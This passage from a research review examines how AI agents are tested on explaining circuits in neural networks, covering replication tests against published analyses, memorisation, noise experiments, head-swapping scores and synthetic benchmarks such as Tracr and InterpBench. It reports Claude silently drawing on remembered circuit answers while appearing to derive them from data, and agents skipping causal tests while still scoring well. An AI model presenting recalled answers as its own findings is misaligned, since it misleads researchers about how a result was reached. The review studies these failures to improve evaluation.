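Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve. In the greater-than circuit, every attention head belongs to one group and every MLP layer to the other, so the type of component is enough to determine its group. On entity tracking, a system that called every head a "value fetcher" would be right 63% of the time. The grouping step also handles each token position separately, as circuit researchers usually do. In the IOI circuit, only the previous-token heads act at the word after the first "John", so splitting by position separates them from the other groups before Claude compares any descriptions.

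### No gain from running experiments

The most important comparison for agents is with a simpler, single-pass system. Haklay and colleagues ran the same tools on 10 prompts, patching with randomly chosen prompts from the task. They then gave Claude Opus 4.1 all the results at once and asked for a description, without letting it request anything more. This system did about as well as the agent.

This fits the result of Parkhamchuk and Payne, whose agent did not beat Delphi either. In the circuit study, both systems start from similar information, since the agent also receives attention patterns and logit-lens results for 10 prompts before its first experiment. That information may be enough to identify the right one of two to seven published descriptions. If so, the later experiments could improve a description without changing its score. The description of head 9.9 is a likely example, since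 it is wrong about how the head finds the name but is still closest to the name movers among the six IOI groups.

The experiments may also have been poorly chosen, or Claude may have already known the answers. The accuracy scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Haklay and colleagues looked more closely at what a replication test measures.

### Doubtful answers in the answer key

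When the agent and the published analysis disagreed, the published description was sometimes less convincing. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) labels head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

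The label has some basis, since a head that attended at random would choose the previous token far less often than this one does. The label was also meant to describe the head's role in the IOI task, whereas the Pile contains many kinds of text. But the replication test would have marked an agent wrong for accurately reporting mixed behaviour.

The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem of this kind. Its 40 value fetcher heads are supposed to attend to the object in the requested box and copy it to the output. For each head, Haklay and colleagues measured over 500 examples how often the head attended most to the correct object, how often the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first, and how often patching in another activation raised the correct object's probability by at least 1%. The table shows four of the heads.

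| Head | Attends most to correct object | Promotes a wrong object most | Patching helps the correct object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Heads 15.5 and 18.3 fit the "value fetcher" label well, but only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half the examples. Five heads promoted a wrong object in more than half. Patching any of the 40 seldom improved the answer, so the heads that behave oddly seem to do little harm. The label may still fit the group's combined output, with some heads supplying the object and others adjusting the result. But an agent that examines only head 24.5 would have little reason to call it a value fetcher, and would lose credit for that when scored against the published analysis.

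### Scores that ignore the research

The replication test scores only the final description, so none of its three measures reflects whether a system tested its ideas. Haklay and colleagues consider such testing a real advantage of the agent over the single-pass system, which could not do it. For instance, to check whether an IOI head responded to grammatical roles in general or only to people, the agent wrote a prompt in which a company and a client discuss terms and the company sends a proposal.

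For head 9.9, the agent concluded that the behaviour does not extend to companies or other non-human names. The published description does not cover this, so the claim does not affect the agent's score, whether it is right or wrong. A replication test therefore cannot detect a new discovery, or an invented one, as long as the rest of the description resembles the published account.

*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) presents MechEvalAgent, which grades an agent's research by checking whether the agent followed its own plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalise. Tan argues that the bottleneck is now reviewing interpretability experiments and deciding whether to trust them, rather than running them. These checks would catch some weak research, such as the remark about evolution, but they would not make the agent's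 experiments worthwhile if a single pass reached equally good conclusions without them.

### Remembering the answer

The most serious problem is that Claude had probably read some of the answers during training. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the name of the IOI circuit and one example sentence, and asked what it knew. Without access to the web or any experiment, Claude named Wang and colleagues' paper and listed all 16 heads in five of the published groups, each with the right role. Its only errors in those groups were two extra duplicate-token heads, 1.4 and 2.2.

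GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately. It correctly named heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but it wrongly listed 7.6 as an S-inhibition head and described 0.1 and 0.10 as previous-token heads instead of duplicate-token heads.

During the analyses, Claude did not say that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's vocabulary, although the single-pass system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on the IOI task, even though Claude could recite the answer when asked. A researcher who saw the differences in wording and the imperfect results might reasonably have concluded that Claude was working everything out from the data.

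Claude could also guess how a circuit works. Asked several times about the entity-tracking circuit, it always replied that it did not recognise the circuit and could not name the heads, but then described how such a circuit would have to work. Early heads would link each object to its box, later ones would find the box in the question, and the last ones would attend to the right object and copy it to the output. This broadly matches the published account, but Claude did not mention that the circuit relies on passing along the position of the right box. Claude also placed the final step in layers 8 to 11, as if the model had 12 layers like GPT-2 small. In the published analysis of LLaMA-7B, the heads that perform this step, called value fetchers, are in layers 14 to 29.

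A rough guess like this can be enough because the judge chooses from only four descriptions. The agent also knows the layer and number of the head it is studying. It could infer from the layer alone that a late head probably writes the answer and an early one probably gathers information. Hiding these numbers would make it harder to identify a head from memory, but the agent could still guess the circuit's likely parts from the task.

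Haklay and colleagues add that only a few circuits have thorough published analyses, so the range of plausible answers is small and the same tasks recur. Khan and colleagues, who also built an agent to explain circuits, single out memorisation when they discuss this study. Memorisation is likely to become a bigger problem with newer models, because the appendix to Haklay and colleagues' paper lists the published groups for all six tasks, head by head. A model trained on that appendix could recall circuits that Claude Opus 4.1 could only guess at.

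### Adding noise to the evidence

Knowing an answer is different from using it, so Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude depended on its experiments. They ran both systems on the IOI task and corrupted the tools' results before Claude received them:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The shuffled result contains the same numbers in a random order. α sets the amount of noise in what Claude gets, from only true results at α = 0 to only shuffled ones at α = 1.

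In an invented example, head 9.9 divides its attention among four words, and α is 0.6.

| | Mary | John | store | gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Corrupted | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The head now appears to attend mostly to "store". But each result is shuffled separately, so on the next prompt the false peak will probably fall on another word, while the recipient's name will still have a weight of at least 0.32. Someone who compared 10 such prompts could work out what the head does.

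The researchers tried values of α from 0.5 to 1, repeating each run with three random seeds. Both systems did almost as well as with the true results up to an α of about 0.7, but their accuracy dropped substantially above that.

The drop shows that memory cannot be the whole explanation. Even at α = 1, Claude had the information that it was studying head 9.9 of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. If it had only been recalling that head's published role, shuffling the results would have made no difference.

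Memory may still have contributed. Accuracy could have stayed stable up to 0.7 because Claude recovered the pattern from noisy data, as in the example, or because it filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The drop at high noise is also compatible with some use of memory. Claude was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might rely on a remembered answer when the data seem to confirm it and abandon that answer otherwise. Memory could then still help when Claude has the true results, which do confirm the remembered answer.

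A more direct test would keep the results intact but change the head's label. If Claude received the results for head 9.9 under the number of an induction head, it would still describe a name mover if it relied on the data, but an induction head if it relied on memory. The noise experiment also covers only IOI, the circuit Claude knew best, so it does not show how much informed guessing helped on the other tasks.

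### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate an agent's groups without a published analysis. Exchanging the weights of two attention heads should hardly affect the model if the heads do the same job, but should change its predictions if they do different jobs.

A head has two sets of weights that can be swapped separately. The query and key weights (KQ) determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. For each pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped one set at a time and compared the model's next-token predictions before and after each swap, using 40 examples of each task.

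The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence D that ACDC uses. For the original predictions P and the new predictions Q, with M as their average,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

It is zero if the predictions are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is then

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

If swapping the KQ weights gives a divergence of 0.04 and swapping the OV weights gives 0.09, the distance is the average of their square roots, ½ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. In the IOI circuit, head 10.0 is a name mover, and the other name movers were closer to it than heads from other groups were.

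To turn the distances into a score for a whole grouping, the researchers used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of groups fits the data. For each head,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score for the grouping is the average over all the heads. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and it is negative when heads are typically closer to another group than to their own.

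Suppose four heads have these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – |

With the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, head A has a = 0.1 and b = (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, so its score is 0.35/0.45 ≈ 0.78. Head B also scores 0.78, and C and D score 0.56 each, giving an average of 0.67. With the groups {A, C} and {B, D}, head A has a = 0.4 and b = (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, so its score is −0.25. The average for that grouping is about −0.19.

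Haklay and colleagues scored the published groups, random groups and the groups from both systems. The scores exclude the Greater-than circuit because the measure covers only attention heads, and all the attention heads in that circuit belong to one group.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average | Single pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
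| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The published groups scored far higher for coherence than random groups, as did both systems' groups on average. The published groups usually scored higher than the systems' averages, by a wide margin on entity tracking but barely on coloured objects. On three of the five tasks, though, at least one run produced a more coherent grouping than the published one. The agent averaged higher than the single-pass system on the two IOI tasks and lower on the other three, so running experiments had no general benefit on this measure either.

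Many of the value fetcher heads for entity tracking failed the check on attention, but the published groups for that task scored 0.17, the second-highest figure in that column. This complicates the earlier criticism of the value fetchers, because the heads may have more in common than their attention patterns suggest.

The researchers also checked whether groupings that scored higher agreed more closely with the published analyses. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank everything in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. τ was 0.74 for IOI on GPT-2 small, 0.51 for acronyms, 0.38 for entity tracking and 0.32 for coloured objects, but only 0.03 for IOI on Pythia-160M. Four of the seven published groups for Pythia contain a single head and so have no within-group distance to measure, which may partly explain the low value.

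The silhouette score is most practical for choosing among runs, since both systems produced noticeably different groupings each time. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the run with the highest score would usually have been closer to the published analysis. On Pythia, choosing by score would have been no better than choosing at random.

Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept. It scores how the agent groups heads but not what the agent writes about them, so a perfect grouping with false descriptions would get a perfect score. Two heads that do the same job in different layers might also look different, because each would receive unfamiliar input after the swap. The check with Kendall's τ relies on the same published groups whose authority the researchers question. The measure also does not guard against memorisation, since a model that recited the published groups would get the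 same score as those groups. Ruling that out requires tests on networks whose workings no model could have read about.

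## How do agents do when the right answer is known?

To ensure that an agent can't answer from memory, researchers can choose a function or a program, build something that carries it out, and ask the agent to work out what they chose. They can also train a secret behaviour into a full-sized model, but that tests how well the agent audits the whole model rather than how well it explains the parts.

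### Functions behind an interface

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) presents more than 2,000 small functions that imitate what parts of a network might do. About 1,000 work on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and the rest on words and facts. The agent can run a function on any input and see the output, but not the code. Some functions behave differently on certain inputs. For example, one gives the capital of any country except those in Asia, and others return noise over a short range of numbers.

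For functions on numbers, the agent has to write code g that imitates the hidden function f. It succeeds if

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. For functions on words, a judge model reads the agent's description and picks the matching example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows GPT-4's success rates. "Concepts" are functions that respond to a subject such as road transport, and "relations" are functions such as country to capital.

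| What GPT-4 had | Numbers | Strings | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ready-made examples | – | – | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Examples, then experiments | – | – | 0.89 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately when it relied on its own experiments. It often chose uninformative inputs, and tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Giving it ten ready-made examples, two of them relevant, solved most of that problem. Running further experiments after that didn't improve its descriptions of concepts but did help with relations, perhaps because a few examples rarely include an exception.

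GPT-4 also misread good data. One function stays at 9.7 and then drops to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the drop came between −6 and 0.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and FIND tests only what an agent can learn from a function's inputs and outputs. Testing whether an agent can explain a network's components requires a network whose components have known roles.

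### A program written into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns an operation on each token separately into an MLP layer, and an operation that selects some positions and averages their values into an attention head.

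One program gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. This is the "proportion of x's" task on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. It has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input "x a c x", the program computes:

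| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled network, an MLP layer computes is_x and an attention head in the next layer takes the average. At the fourth token, the head gives each of the four tokens a weight of ¼, so it outputs

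¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = ½

Compiled networks are unusually neat. Most of their weights are zero, and this one's residual stream has 14 dimensions, each reserved for one labelled quantity, with no superposition. A tool could exploit that neatness and then fail on a network that learned its weights from data.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compressed version of the residual stream. The x program fitted into six dimensions without losing accuracy. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers didn't match the program's steps, so the program no longer described the network exactly. The compressed network seemed to store each token's destination as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate slot for each possible destination.

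### A more natural network with the same circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new networks to match a program's intermediate steps as well as its output. They assigned each step to a component and penalised the network in three cases:

- It gives the wrong output on an ordinary input.
- Patching a component in the circuit has a different effect from making the same swap in the program.
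- Patching a component outside the circuit changes the output.

For example, the x program outputs 0, 0, 0 on "c a b". If is_x instead takes its values from "x a x", which are 1, 0, 1, the output becomes 1, 1/2, 2/3. The network has to give the same new output when the activation of its first MLP layer is replaced with the one from "x a x". If the network detected x's somewhere else, this patch would not have that effect, and training would penalise the network.

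InterpBench contains 86 such networks, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. On the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues used to compare circuit searches, ACDC and EAP-IG did well and plain EAP did poorly. EAP had mostly done better than ACDC when Syed and colleagues compared them against circuits found by hand, though on different networks.

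### An agent that has to test its ideas

InterpBench records where each step of a program takes place, but it has no descriptions for an agent to match. Khan and colleagues wrote them by tracing each component back to its line of the program. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 circuits with 163 components. They left out IOI because an agent might remember it, as Haklay and colleagues found that Claude did. Each component has a one-sentence description and one of five tags:

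| Tag | Kind of component | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | 72 | Transforms the value at each position |
| Combiner | MLP layer | 33 | Merges two or more signals |
| Indicator | MLP layer | 15 | Detects a property of a token |
| Aggregator | Attention head | 32 | Summarises several positions |
| Router | Attention head | 11 | Copies content from one position to another |

They also built an agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It receives the list of components in the circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It then works through four stages:

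1. **Observe.** For one component, the agent plans an observation, writes code to record activations or attention patterns, and summarises the results.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes what the component does.
3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching, and states what the hypothesis predicts. It then runs the experiment and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If not, it returns to stage 2, with a limit of three hypotheses per component.
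4. **Explain.** After studying every component, it sees the five tags for the first time, assigns one to each component and writes the descriptions. It also states what task the whole network performs.

In the trained version of the x program, the first MLP layer detects x's and head 1.2 computes the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running HyVE, observed that the MLP layer's output for an x was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of one another. It guessed that the layer was an x detector and tested this by patching the output for a "c" into the position of an x, and vice versa. The effects were 0.97 and 0.99 on a normalised scale, so the network behaved almost as if the letters themselves had changed. The tag and the description were both correct.

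Head 1.2 was harder. It computes the running fraction of x's by attending equally to every token so far, but according to one description, it attends mainly to the x's. If it gave each x in "x a c x" a weight of 0.4 and each other letter 0.1, it would compute 0.8 instead of 0.5. The planned test was to ablate the head and check how the damage varied with the true fraction. This would show that the head matters for the fraction, but not how it divides its attention.

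### How well did the models do?

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every component's description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower score counted. Human ratings of a sample agreed well with these scores.

| Model | Correct tags | Description score | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
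| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that called every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would score 0.64 (104 of 163 components). The task scores are also a weak test of interpretability, because an agent may be able to guess the task from the examples. HyVE is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with what it has found in the network.

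The description score is the most informative of the three, and the best model reached only 0.59. The score is strict because it takes the lower of two judgments, but the circuits were small, averaging fewer than two components each. Gemini and Claude scored almost the same, though Gemini cost $0.40 per circuit and Claude $1.76.

### Good guesses, weak tests

Khan and colleagues examined 17 components from 10 tasks by hand to find out where the agents went wrong. They rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations and whether the planned experiment would test it, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column covers all the code the agents ran on the benchmark.

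| Model | Hypothesis follows from observations | Experiment tests the hypothesis | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

For each of the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations. Most failures came later, in the design and coding of experiments. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but many produced no usable evidence because almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. Common coding errors included mismatched array sizes, misuse of the interpretability library and not accounting for the start-of-text marker.

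An agent can design an experiment that leaves part of its hypothesis untested. In a network that flags spam words, the agent observed that a few neurons dominated the output of the first MLP layer. It proposed that the layer detects spam patterns by collecting information from earlier tokens, which the observation did not support. It planned to patch the layer at the spam words, ablate one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would show that the layer matters, but not whether it collects information from earlier tokens.

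The ratings are limited evidence. One of the researchers rated all the hypotheses, and the two people who rated the experiments often disagreed (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A hypothesis can also follow from the observations and still be false.

Khan and colleagues got firmer support by repeating the whole benchmark, once without the observation stage and once without the validation stage.

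| Model | Description: full | No observation | No validation | Task: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Validation raised description scores by 0.07 for Claude and 0.06 for Gemini, whose code usually ran, but by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen, whose code often failed. This difference would be expected if broken code were preventing good experiments from running. The gains contrast with those of Haklay and colleagues, whose agent did no better than a single pass on published circuits. Experiments may matter more when the model cannot recall or guess the answer, although the two agents also differ in design.

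Even so, Claude's untested first guesses accounted for most of its score, so an agent can do fairly well without testing anything. Khan and colleagues saw this when they gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had the same information as HyVE but no set routine. It made a causal intervention in only 15 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

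HyVE scored higher than Claude Code on tags and descriptions, but both agents identified the task 76.7% of the time. The task score therefore did not reflect that Claude Code had skipped causal tests in more than half the cases. A correct answer does not show that an agent ran any experiments, so a user who wants a tested explanation has to check which ones it ran.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

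Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. In 2025 Mamidanna and colleagues identified a circuit that this model uses to complete sums of the form "A+B+C=". Khan and colleagues selected 10 components and worked out what each one does by running their own interventions on 99 sums that the model always got right. They deliberately included four components that seem to carry the answer, even though removing them makes little or no difference.

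| Component | Role | Accuracy with it switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Brings the first number to the final token | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Brings the second number | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Brings the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | Further backup for the third number | No loss |
| MLP layer 20 | Builds intermediate features | 74% |
| MLP layer 29 | Points towards the answer, but redundant | 100% |
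| MLP layer 31 | Points towards the answer, but redundant | 99% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | Point towards the answer, but redundant | 100% each |

The backups became visible only when the researchers switched off several heads together. With head 15.3 already off, switching off 15.31 cut accuracy from 75% to 41%, and switching off 16.1 as well cut it to 12%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first hypothesized that head 16.1 is a main carrier of the third number, but rejected this when switching the head off did not lower accuracy. It then proposed that the head is a backup and tested this by switching it off together with heads 15.3 and 15.31. Accuracy fell, as the new hypothesis predicted. An agent that stopped after the first experiment might have concluded that the head does nothing.

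Three people rated each description, and the majority decided:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had the highest description score on the benchmark, got seven of the 10 wrong. It often took a component's attention to a certain position, or a strong logit-lens signal for the answer, as proof that the model relied on that component. This mistake is easy to make with MLP layer 31, where the logit lens puts the right answer among its top five tokens for 57% of the sums, even though the model hardly relies on the layer.

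This test covers one circuit with 10 components, and the correct answer again comes from a human analysis. But the models are unlikely to have memorised that analysis, because Mamidanna and colleagues published it after the models' reported training cut-offs.

### Are the test networks too simple?

The benchmark's networks are far simpler than a language model. Each performs one small algorithm, and HyVE is told which components matter. Few of the difficulties in Llama-3-8B, such as backups and misleading logit-lens signals, are likely to arise in a two-part circuit. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gemini's results show why a high score on these networks is weak evidence that an agent can explain a large model.

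A low score is more informative, because an agent that receives a two-part circuit and still describes one part wrongly is unlikely to do better when it has to find the parts itself. A known program also lets researchers settle disputes that they cannot settle with a published analysis. When an agent disagreed with the "value fetcher" label for entity tracking, it was unclear whether the agent or the label was right. But researchers can check the claim that head 1.2 prefers x's against the program and see that it is wrong. They can also replace these networks once models have read about them, since Gupta and colleagues trained each one in about one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

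### What have newer models done?

The models that Khan and colleagues tested are several generations old. There seem to be no results yet on how well the models of late 2026 explain circuits with known roles. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models try to read or repair a network's weights.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that plays the computer game Breakout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the network's weights directly, without training. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each received the weights and the rules of the game, and had to translate the network into ordinary code without running it. Each model's code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

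That explanation is complete and correct, but the network is very sparse, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks in the usual way on three games they had designed, Astra could tell where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, including what each action did.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets ten tasks that require reading a network without running it, such as finding the induction heads in a transformer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. The models did much worse when they had to decide whether a requested change to a network was possible. On those tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, about the same as guessing.

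Agents can also be tested against a known answer in networks that learned from data, by planting faults for them to repair. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant two or three faults in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million parameters, for instance by putting some neurons in the wrong order. Nineteen current models then tried to restore each network's performance within 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network, without being told that anyone had changed it. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average. GPT-6.2 Sol came second with 49%, and Claude Fable 5.2 recovered 33%.

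Most models could find the faults. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a layer in a hypothesis, that layer contained a fault 84% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But Sonnet repaired only 4% of the networks, while Astra repaired 73%. The most common failure was to make a correct change and then undo it because the score had not improved. Faro and colleagues had designed the faults so that fixing one alone would barely improve the score, much as switching off head 16.1 alone had no effect in Llama-3-8B. Astra kept about half of the changes that didn't immediately improve the score, while most models kept a quarter to a third.

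As Khan and colleagues also found, the agents often had the right idea but drew the wrong conclusion from a test. The best models are improving quickly, though. No model released before September 2026 repaired more than one of the 42 networks. More time also helped. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours. HyVE's scores from earlier in 2026 may therefore understate what current models could do. A repair benchmark cannot show by how much, because it scores whether the network works again, which an agent can achieve without explaining what any component does.

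## What if the human analysis was wrong?

A replication test treats a published human analysis as the right answer. Haklay and colleagues found reasons to doubt some of those answers, including the "previous-token" label on a head that often attended to other tokens. Researchers have also disagreed about networks with a single hidden layer, trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely, where errors are more surprising than in large language models, which are hard to study.

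### Two explanations of one network

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and has to output ab, the single shuffle equivalent to doing b and then a.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every shuffle g in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the shuffles, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network works in three steps:

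1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)). Here c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

The score is highest when c = ab. For the representation that mattered most in their main network, the score is the number of cards that c and ab put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that puts three of the five cards in the right place scores 2.

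The evidence looked strong. Scores of this form, from two representations, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Chughtai and colleagues then removed the part of the hidden layer's activations that matched ρ(ab) in the main representation. The network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched only ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference, although they accounted for most of the activity in the neurons involved.

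In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and described a different algorithm. They noticed that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few values, one for each of several sets of shuffles called cosets. In the simplest case, a coset contains all the shuffles that move a given card to a given place.

One of their neurons concerns whether card 5, which starts in place 5, ends up in place 1. The neuron takes one number from each shuffle, adds them, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

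| Place p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves card 5 to place p | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the card in place p to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves card 5 to place 2 and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, card 5 ends up in place 1. The numbers cancel, and the neuron outputs 0. If the second shuffle instead leaves the card in place 1 where it is, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2 and the neuron becomes active, which rules out card 5 in place 1. A negative sum rules it out too, but the neuron outputs 0 for negative sums, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed. When active, these neurons lower the scores of the candidates that put card 5 in place 1. With neurons for all 25 combinations of card and place, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

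The network's output may not be enough to decide between the two accounts. Suppose, as a simplification, that the neurons for each combination output exactly 1 whenever they rule it out. A candidate then loses one point for every misplaced card, so the right answer scores 0 and an answer with three cards right scores −2. These are the trace scores minus 4. Only differences between logits affect a network's predictions, so both sets of scores would give the same predictions.

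Stander and colleagues backed their account with causal experiments, as Chughtai and colleagues had. Stander's team put a lot of effort into working out why the two accounts disagreed, and concluded that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### What both teams had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. Chughtai and colleagues had observed that each neuron draws on a single representation, and Stander and colleagues that its inputs are constant on cosets. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues left open how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues did not explain why the network uses its particular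 numbers, when many other sets would also cancel in the right cases.

The missing fact is that all 25 combinations share one list of five numbers, so the right answer wins by the same margin whichever two shuffles the network receives. This also explains why networks in the first paper learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs at least 25 neurons for a full set, while the rare one needs 100.

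To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into computer-generated proofs that a network answers at least a certain share of the 14,400 possible questions correctly. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones, and counts the questions where a difference that large would not change the answer.

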